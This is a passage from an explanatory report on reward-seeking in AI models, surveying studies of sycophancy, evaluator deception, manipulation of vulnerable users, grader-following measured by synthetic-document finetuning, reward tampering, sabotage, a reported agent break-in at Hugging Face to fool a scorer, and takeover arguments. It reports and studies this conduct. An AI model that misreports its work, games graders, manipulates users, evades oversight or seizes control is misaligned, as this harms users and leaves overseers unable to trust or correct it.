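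The second task was programming. In a pilot study, evaluators typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues gave the model a reward whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This crude check correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between people's verdicts.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge the models' outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. Readers had three minutes for each answer and programmers had ten, and correct verdicts earned more money. (The time limits applied only to this evaluation. The people whose judgments trained the first reward model had none.)

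| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. The evaluators hadn't become lazier either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on each program after the models' training and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were correct. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

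Before RLHF, the model's case for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented statistics more believable. Its faulty programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up on reading them and relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that detects faulty code from a model trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

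Both models were small by today's standards and the evaluators had only minutes to check answers, so the effect may differ in size with newer systems or more careful checking. But nobody had designed the rewards to encourage deception, and Chatbot Arena votes were a widely accepted source of human preferences.

### Targeting the users most open to manipulation

Thumbs-up ratings come from the person the assistant is talking to, so an assistant trained on them can adapt to that person's weaknesses. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with language models that played the users and supplied the ratings, because repeatedly exposing real people to such an assistant would have been costly and ethically doubtful. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training. After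 each round of conversations, they trained it to make its best-rated replies more likely and its worst-rated ones less likely.

In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing. Users tended to give a poor rating when told about the error, and within a few rounds the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs or stealing, and the assistant learned to encourage them. It also learned to play down the dangers when advising people who were undecided about something risky, and to endorse even extreme political opinions.

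Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did in their experiment. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the assistant learned to encourage them and give everyone else sensible advice. It told them apart by details in their background, even when the background didn't say that the user was gullible. Telling users apart earns higher ratings because an assistant that treats everyone the same can please at most 98% of them, while one that can identify the 2% can please everyone.

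Such behaviour is hard to find. In this 2% version, the assistant scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable. Even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data, they did little to stop the harmful behaviour, although they improved the test scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying and learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to recognise as misconduct.

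The researchers wrote the exploitable users themselves, so the experiment can't show how common such people are, but it does show that a model can learn through training to find them if they exist. The same pattern appeared in another family of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### How sycophantic newer models are, and why

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to elicit unjustified agreement. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, but not the newest systems of late 2026. Rates of unjustified agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models, so a developer can evidently train a useful assistant that rarely does this. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate for all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile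 of someone else made little difference.

It is less clear how much of this sycophancy comes from ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came when one model was trained with automatically checkable rewards.

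Ratings may still contribute to sycophancy. Before preference training, developers train a model to imitate good answers, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other companies' models wrote many of the answers used in this step. Those models had already been through preference training, so raters' tastes may have entered indirectly. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data also looked more sycophantic than the rejected ones, judging by the models' internal activity.

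*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings by separating two behaviours across 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every base model (a model trained only to predict text) deferred to claims in the prompt. Abandoning an answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every model with further training. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) likewise found that base models generally held out longer against user pressure. When pressed to accept an unethical view, for example, one 72-billion-parameter base model held out for an average of 1.77 turns out of five, compared with 1.32 for its instruction-trained version.

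Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models often dropped correct answers under pressure. The difference may lie in the kind of pressure. Their simulated users proposed a wrong answer and backed it with reasons and citations, so the test may partly have measured deference to claims.

Software graders can introduce a preference for agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model with an AI judge that followed such instructions, and another with a judge told to favor the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of unjustified agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind of judge and 36.9% with the second. The gap had grown steadily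 from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. They had picked 20 values likely to have this effect, and with 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

### A habit of agreeing or a prediction about the rater?

These experiments show that ratings can diverge from people's interests and that training can widen the difference. They provide much less evidence about whether a sycophantic model has any beliefs about who is rating it. A model that had picked up a habit of agreeing would produce the same words as an approval predictor, which would agree with a user because it expected agreement to score well.

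Several of the results fit a habit at least as well as they fit a prediction of the overseer's approval. Base models defer to claims although nobody has rated their answers, presumably because people do so in the text the models learned from. Claude 1.3 apologised for nearly every answer that a user questioned, which looks more like a reflex than a judgment about what would please. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the training reward came from a script that ran two tests, so the model had no human grader to learn about. People still became more likely to accept its incorrect programs after training.

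Other results suggest that sycophancy is more selective. The 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed wrongly with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but with only 14% from users who seemed open to it. A model that predicts approval would behave this way, but so would one that imitates ordinary conversation, because people also avoid contradicting someone who plainly doesn't want to be contradicted.

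Williams and colleagues' assistant comes closest to an approval predictor, since it changed its behaviour according to how a user was likely to rate it. But training could have taught it to associate certain user backgrounds with encouragement, without representing ratings at all. When the researchers had the assistant reason before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though it was often willing to manipulate people for their supposed benefit. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the advice, so it doesn't show whether the assistant was predicting approval.

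An experiment has to change the grader but keep the user the same to separate the two explanations. Suppose a payroll manager tells an assistant that some incorrect overtime figures look right. An assistant with a habit of agreeing confirms the figures, and so does one that expects the manager to rate its answer. If both then learn that an auditor who has recalculated the pay will rate the answer instead, the first still agrees with the manager, but the second corrects the mistake. Most tests of sycophancy vary only the user's beliefs or behavior, so they can't distinguish these two assistants.

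## Do today's models act on their beliefs about the grader?

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published experiments much like the example of the payroll manager and the auditor. They changed what models believed about their grader, kept the tasks the same, and checked whether the models' behaviour changed.

Watching the models work would not have been enough, because a reward-seeker behaves as its developer intends whenever the grader rewards that. Reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer sometimes helps. Højmark and colleagues describe a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 model that was supposed to give a random odd number. It noticed stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers, reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. But a model can act on a belief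 without writing it down, and its reasoning often contains several conflicting considerations, any of which might have produced the answer.

The team therefore measures reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. A model can reward hack out of habit, and a reward-seeker might never cheat because it expects the grader to penalise cheating. The definition covers models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining. A model can also count as a reward-seeker when it writes code but not when it chats.

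### Changing what a model believes

The easiest method is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe it or may suspect a test. When the team tried this with GPT-5.5, the model considered whether the prompt was a "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI".

Their main experiments used synthetic document finetuning instead. The researchers had a language model write thousands of articles, memos, transcripts and other documents as if some claim were true, then trained the model under study on them. The model comes to treat the claim as background knowledge, so the test prompt doesn't have to mention it. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on it, because the model might copy that behaviour if they did.

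At first the team instilled one preference at a time, and the results were misleading. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU regulation that required list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the regulation, and used list comprehensions. Its style changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the change didn't show whom it was trying to please. Similarly, a well-meaning model that learns a grader rewards list comprehensions may reasonably conclude that users like them too.

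The solution was to set the grader against a rival, a method the team calls contrastive synthetic document finetuning:

1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train the first copy on documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, a longer way of doing the same thing.
3. Train the second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each one uses list comprehensions.

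The first copy uses more list comprehensions if the model follows the grader, and the second uses more if it follows users. Siding with the grader can't be a way of giving users what they want, because the documents state that users want the opposite of what the grader wants.

The team repeated this with two other style choices, one between single and double quotation marks and one between two ways of handling errors. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or EU law instead of users, and set the rivals against each other. EU law served as a control because they expected it to have little influence on how a model writes code.

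### The formula for the gap

Let *f* be one of the two styles and R the share of a copy's programs that use it. Then:

Grader gap = R(grader wants *f*, rival wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, rival wants *f*)

For example, if the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the model follows the rival more than the grader.

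Percentage points work badly for styles that are already very common or very rare. A style that appears in 97% of programs can't become more than 3 points more common, however much the model cares about its grader. For most comparisons the team therefore converts each rate to log-odds before subtracting:

Log-odds gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the two rates in the first formula. A rate of 0% or 100% would make the result infinite, so the team adds one imaginary program with the style and one without it to each count.

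### What changed during o3's training

The main results come from four checkpoints of an RL run that OpenAI used to make o3 more capable, before any safety training. For each checkpoint, the team trained 36 copies, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks, ten of which tempted the model to misbehave, for example by falsifying a compliance report. For this comparison, they looked only at the style of the code.

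The grader's influence on the model grew during training. Averaged over the 14 sets, the grader's lead over each of the three alternatives (users, leadership and EU law) was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first, and the team's statistical model put the probability of an increase at close to 100% in each case. The gaps among the alternatives changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to everything it had learned about other people's preferences.

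The increase was clear on short Python exercises but uncertain on a set of longer ones. In coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

The team then tested honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The model is given a programming task that it can finish only by using a certain file-editing tool, but to get the access it needs, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

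| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the log-odds are ln(0.87/0.13), or about 1.90, and ln(0.09/0.91), or about −2.31, a difference of about 4.2. For the early checkpoint, they are −0.41 and −1.15, a difference of about 0.75. Believing that the grader rewards completion instead of honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training, but only by about 2 earlier.

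The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise before the document training, about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded completion. Only the belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. One would expect this from a model that normally assumes its grader checks only whether the task is finished. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because all the documents discuss honesty at length.

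In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but then reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It made the promise, then used the tool anyway without telling the user. A second honesty test, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports, also produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late one.

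### Other explanations for the growing gap

The gap might have grown only because later checkpoints made better use of the documents, whose claims they mentioned more often in their reasoning. But every checkpoint could name the grader's preference when asked directly, and the gap still grew when the team counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. This second check is weak, because on the ten tempting sets of tasks it left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. The trend also appeared in plain percentages and among answers with reasoning of similar length.

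It is harder to rule out that programming tasks simply prompt the checkpoints to reason about graders. Their reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than those of the other authorities, which it hardly ever mentioned. A reward-seeker's reasoning would mention its grader, but so might that of a model that had come to associate code with automatic tests. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing the grader against Python's official style guide, which is also closely tied to code, but they have not run that experiment. They do point out that the gap also grew in scenarios far from routine programming.

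The document training may also have had side effects. The team didn't compare the models before and after it on a wide range of unrelated prompts. Most results come from a single training run per setting. When the team repeated one setting five times with an earlier recipe, the rates stayed within 6 points of each other, but any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one RL run, and most of the tasks were short. o3 is also several generations old, and newer models may be harder to test this way. If a model realised that someone had planted its beliefs, it could hide its real preferences. The team searched about 80,000 answers for signs of such suspicion and found one in which a model wondered whether what it had learned about the grader might be a red herring. The search could find only doubts that the models wrote down.

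### Models with known loyalties

To check that the method identifies the authority a model is trying to please, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. One learned to please the grader, another users, and the third OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the gaps always favoured the authority that version was trained to please. For instance, when the documents put the grader and users in conflict, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points in its use of list comprehensions.

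The user-pleasing version passed on these exercises but slightly favoured the grader over users on the other three sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had been the least successful. When asked directly whom it tried to satisfy, the user-pleasing version named users 82% of the time, while the other two versions named their own authority 99% and 94% of the time. Even so, the training moved the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks. A change in a model's gap is therefore more informative than the gap's absolute size, and a small gap in the grader's favour doesn't prove that a model puts its grader first.

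Stating the preferences in the prompt passed a similar check. When the team instructed the o3 checkpoints to please one authority above all others, this method correctly identified which one. But without those instructions, the method didn't show the increase found with the documents. The team tried placing the preferences in three parts of the prompt, and in two of them the early checkpoint leaned further towards the grader than the late one.

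Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint's more frequent reasoning about tests distorted these results. That checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would reduce its gaps. They trust the documents more partly because the documents gave the result they expected, that reward-seeking grows during RL. There is good reason to expect this because tracking the grader increases reward in many kinds of task, but the expectation isn't independent evidence. Someone who doubts it has more reason to worry about the disagreement between the two methods.

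### Models trained to reward hack

A better check used two models that Redwood Research had trained for another project. Redwood had rewarded them for passing tests on coding tasks, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues gave each model short Python exercises involving list comprehensions and measured its average gap over the three rivals.

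| Model | Grader gap before reward-hacking training | Grader gap after it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, and a narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't lead a model to build lists the way the grader prefers. Training on one kind of cheating therefore seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. Redwood also noticed that gpt-oss-120b responded more strongly to the training than Kimi and reasoned more openly about reward, which matches the difference in the table. Kimi comes from another company, Moonshot, so the OpenAI grader and leadership in the documents may have mattered less to its behaviour.

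*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) had already used synthetic documents in a similar way. According to Højmark and colleagues, Marks's team taught a model what reward models favour, and the model then behaved accordingly, even in cases it had not met in training. This supports the idea that beliefs about grading can guide behaviour in new situations. But the researchers had set out to give the model a hidden objective, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

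### What models write about oversight

In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the word for reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario given to the model. For example, a model is metagaming if it reasons about what hidden tests will run after it submits its code.

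Metagaming became more common during o3's RL run, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. One form of it, reasoning that the task may be an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of answers on alignment tests, although the training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because in one test metagaming increased steadily while reasoning length hardly changed. The model also developed its own words for oversight, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard".

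A model that metagames is not necessarily a reward-seeker, since it may think about what a grader wants and then ignore it. It may also be wrong about what the grader wants. In one test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the model reasoned about oversight much more by the end of the run than at the start, but misbehaved about as much. The increase in metagaming shows that the model had more of the beliefs a reward-seeker would need, but not whether it acted on them.

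### What models leave unwritten

A model can also be aware of its grader without showing it in its written reasoning. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review by Højmark and colleagues, makes this point using Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (May 2026), a report on the model and its pre-release tests. According to the review, Anthropic used a monitor that reads the model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the RL episodes it sampled, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

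Højmark and colleagues also summarise the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic found that the model's internal activity differed between training tasks that were easier and harder to exploit. This difference grew clearer during training, and unwritten reasoning about graders became more common. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

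The last result is the most informative because it suggests that the model was using what it represented about the grader. It is not conclusive, since interfering with a model's internal activity can also make it worse at its task. It also does not show whether the model would side with the grader or the developer if they disagreed, which the document experiments were designed to measure.

### What safety training changes

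The o3 checkpoints in the document experiments had received no safety training, unlike the models that people use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the last checkpoint of the RL run with the o3 that OpenAI released. The table gives the share of answers that contained metagaming in three of their tests.

| Test | Before safety training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% |
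| Recording figures honestly under pressure | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Not underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the test with recorded figures, misbehaviour also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had learned to keep its thoughts about oversight out of its written reasoning. But in the test of deliberate underperformance, where a high score would block the model's release, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

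Models may also behave better in tests partly because they have become better at recognising them. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that some of the alignment training his team tried at least doubled the models' awareness of being evaluated.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test, in which a model has to choose between its instructions and a hint that the opposite answer earns reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the released o3, sometimes even when the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning, after convincing itself that the warning was a bluff. A commenter on the post suggested that safety training had either undone the drive towards reward or masked it. A researcher on the project replied that it was "definitely not completely undone", since the released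 o3 still reward hacks.

Evidence on other released models is mixed. gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader by 33 points before anyone trained it to reward hack, while Kimi K2.5 had almost no gap. Højmark and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, which had been through safety training, only by stating the preferences in the prompt. The model clearly favoured the grader when they put the preferences in the developer's instructions. When they put them in the user's message, its gaps against the two rivals were 19 and 40 points, but adding one line that hinted at a hidden purpose changed them to −9 and −5. Results this unstable are weak evidence about GPT-5.5's underlying motives.

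Further RL can also weaken earlier training in good behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small open model on a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. They then gave it more RL on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. In the original model, which had not been trained on the rules, this RL raised the rate of cheating on one set of impossible coding problems from 3% to 38%. Models trained on the rules still learned to cheat on such problems, and automatic monitors caught fewer of their hacks. The earlier training still had some effect, since these models cheated less than those without it on short written tasks unlike the coding ones. The study measured reward hacking, not beliefs about graders, so the models may have learned only a habit of cheating.

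### Pursuit or reflex in everyday use?

The same question came up in an argument over *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an online essay that distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from trained reflexes. Its author complains that Claude Opus models tend to make work look more successful than it is. A user can easily get the model to agree that the user dislikes this, but the model keeps doing it. A model that was trying to please the user, or even to fool a careless judge into thinking the user was pleased, should be able to stop.

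A researcher who had worked on the document experiments cited them in reply as evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader wants. The critic already accepted this, but argued that the problems people meet in everyday use are mostly reflexes. Both could be right. The o3 checkpoints changed their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader changed, which a fixed reflex can't explain, but the same training could also have given them many reflexes.

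Another commenter suggested that whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader depends on how easy the grader is to predict. When a model can guess exactly what earns reward, it may focus entirely on that. When the grader applies many criteria that reflect what users want, the easiest way to score well may be to do helpful work. OpenAI's figures suggest that explicit metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding assistant, Codex, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These figures count only metagaming that the models wrote down, so they don't measure how often a model adjusts its work to an imagined grader without mentioning it.

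## Does the gap become more dangerous as systems grow more capable?

A coding assistant that adjusts its work to an imagined grader can do only limited harm if all it can do is write a neat but useless patch. More capable systems can raise their scores by predicting more accurately what the overseer will miss, changing what the overseer believes, or gaining access to the software that records the score. They also do more work that nobody checks.

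### Better forecasts of the overseer's mistakes

In the payroll example, a patch that hides the error message earns 8 if the overseer doesn't test it and 1 if they do, while an honest repair earns 6. Suppose an approval-seeker has to fix 100 such faults, and the overseer will forget to test ten of them. If it can't tell which ten, hiding the message earns 1.7 on average, so it repairs all 100. If it can tell, it hides the message in those ten cases.

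| Approval-seeker's forecast | Faults repaired | Average rating | Average worth to the overseer's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell which faults will go untested | 100 | 6 | 9 |
| Can tell | 90 | 6.2 | 8.3 |

The system's motives are the same in both rows, but better forecasting raises its ratings and makes its work worse. A system that pursued the overseer's aims and had the same forecasts would repair all 100 faults and could remind the overseer about the ten missing tests.

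Wang and colleagues expect reward hacking to escalate as models improve. In their account, models first exaggerate features that graders like, then find shortcuts that look like valid reasoning, then exploit a judge's blind spots, and finally interfere with the tests, tools or logs that people use for oversight. This sequence sorts known cases but doesn't measure how quickly any form of reward hacking grows with capability. Some evidence points the other way. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger language models didn't begin to over-optimise any sooner than smaller ones.

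### Influence over the overseer

An approval-seeker can also raise its ratings by changing the overseer's views. It might convince the payroll overseer that testing pay slips is a waste of time. An aim-pursuer may also try to change the overseer's mind, for example about the overtime rule, but it would do so to get the pay right.

A model doesn't need much ability to win approval without serving the overseer's aims. In experiments described earlier, a model with 7 billion parameters became better at convincing people of wrong answers, and one with 8 billion learned to pick out the few simulated users who would reward bad advice. Neither experiment shows how much more influence a stronger model would have.

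An AI that seeks a person's approval could turn to coercion if it became powerful enough. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical chess-playing AI that has learned to make a person want to press its reward button. It does this by playing good chess while it is weak, but can threaten or blackmail the person once it is stronger. The person could not predict this change from its record of good chess.

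### Access to the score

Reward tampering means interfering with the process that calculates or records the reward. A system that pursues a high recorded score has a reason to do this. An aim-pursuer doesn't, because changing a recorded 6 to a 10 doesn't improve anyone's pay. An agent that goes by the overseer's considered approval doesn't either, because the overseer would object.

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether a model could progress from mild gaming to tampering with its own reward. They trained it on a series of tasks that it could game by doing anything from flattering users' political views to marking unfinished checklist items as done. They then gave it a task that its training had never included, in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also altered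 tests that might have revealed the edit. A model that hadn't been trained on the earlier gaming tasks never tampered in 100,000 attempts. Training the model to stop the milder forms of gaming reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

The rate was very low and the tasks were artificial. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about some ways of cheating, then trained it in real coding environments from Anthropic's own training in which those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to deceive people about its goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage work. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the code in 12% of attempts. (This spread largely disappeared when the training prompts allowed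 the cheating, a method called inoculation prompting.)

Nobody had rewarded the sabotage, so a desire for high scores doesn't readily explain it. Training that rewards cheating may therefore produce worse motives than reward-seeking, including some that developers wouldn't expect from the scoring.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), staff from Redwood Research and METR, an outside evaluator, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought.

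A flaw in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete in the required way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. They already had answers that would have earned full marks. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached in a forbidden way, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it.

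METR had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. The system labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer. It labeled about 60% as mainly trying to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

The agents' behaviour depended on what they believed about their grader, even though the belief was false. The o3 checkpoints behaved the same way when researchers planted beliefs in them. OpenAI wanted to find out what its models could do, so an agent pursuing that aim would have reported that the impossible task was impossible. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered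 alerting people to the hacking or cheating, and none of them did.

A desire for reward doesn't explain everything the agents did, however. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The agents also occasionally showed restraint towards people. One was able to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents whether it should. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first dropped the idea. Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did.

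METR did not investigate how training had led to this behaviour. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and one researcher noted that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Still, the incident shows how capability can make the gap more dangerous. A weak agent that tries to fool its scorer probably just fails the task, but these agents could work for days, divide up the tasks and break into another company's systems.

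### Work that nobody checks

An approval-seeker puts its effort where somebody might look, whereas an aim-pursuer would take as much care over the parts that nobody will inspect. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen describes this problem in fitness-seekers, the wider group that includes reward-seekers. They try to do well only in ways that people can check, and Mallen calls the result "Potemkin work", after the fake villages with impressive fronts.

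Mallen expects this to harm safety research more than research that makes AI more capable. Researchers can test a new training method by running it and seeing whether benchmark scores rise, but it is much harder to tell whether a plan for controlling a future system is sound. A company that uses AI for both kinds of research could make rapid progress on capabilities while becoming falsely confident about safety. Mallen acknowledges that sloppy work might also slow AI development, which would help if people used the extra time to do the safety research themselves.

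METR's investigators faced a similar difficulty. They had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. One agent described an attacker's deceptive conduct without pointing out that it was malicious and deceptive. Another missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. METR saw no outright lying by the agents that reported on the deceptive conduct, and careless analysis is poor evidence of a bad motive. Mallen notes that models may do worse on such work simply because training gave them little useful feedback on it.

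### Same diagnosis, different forecasts

Field reports that Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, warned in his November 2026 lectures in Toronto that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he began by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover, he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and that people would be no more able to stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026).

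In Patel's summary of an interview with him, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to work for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single existing approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence. OpenAI acknowledged the underlying problem in 2023. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, who wrote that training on human feedback relies on people's ability to supervise AI and so would not scale to systems much smarter than people.

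The economist Daron Acemoglu agrees about the cause but is less alarmed. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he blames training that relentlessly optimises for imperfect measures such as user approval and task completion. He suspects that companies distort a model's general behaviour each time they retrain the whole model for another speciality. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and systems that stick to well-defined fields such as legal work. He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better.

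MacDiarmid and colleagues' results support part of this, since rewarding cheating on coding tasks affected the model's behaviour well beyond coding. A system that can only read and draft contracts also has fewer ways to reach its scorer. But a narrow task is not enough, because each agent in the Hugging Face attack had one specific task with a simple test of success, and many went outside that task when they couldn't pass the test. The protection would have to come from limiting what a system can do, which would also make it less useful.

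Much of the disagreement is about whether companies can train and monitor their models well enough. Christiano doubts that existing methods can train and monitor superintelligence well enough, whereas Acemoglu is writing mainly about companies' current models. Experiments on today's models can't settle the question, and Christiano's 10% is a personal judgment.

### Why a modest goal can still be dangerous

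Mallen thinks fitness-seekers are dangerous, but probably less so than systems with hidden long-term goals. A system of the latter kind may want control of the whole world's resources, can wait years for an opportunity, and shares its goal with every copy of itself. A reward-seeker differs in three ways:

- It wants something that people can cheaply give it.
- It cares only about its own current reward, so it would readily report another copy's misconduct if that paid.
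- It has to act now, so developers will probably notice its cheating before it becomes very powerful.

The Hugging Face incident gives mixed support for these reassurances. OpenAI could presumably have satisfied the agents by passing them all, though that would have made the test worthless. People also noticed what had happened. But the agents were much less selfish than the argument requires. Hundreds of them cooperated, and some gave up their own chances for the group.

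Even a system that wants very little might take control by force if that were the most reliable way to get what it wants. Suppose a system wants only full marks for its current task and has a 97% chance of getting them if it cooperates. It could instead try to seize control of the scoring and prevent anyone from interfering. It would get full marks if this worked and nothing if it failed, so it prefers to seize control whenever its chance of success is above 97%. A weak system has almost no chance of succeeding, so it cooperates, but a very capable one might put its chance at 99% and seize control.

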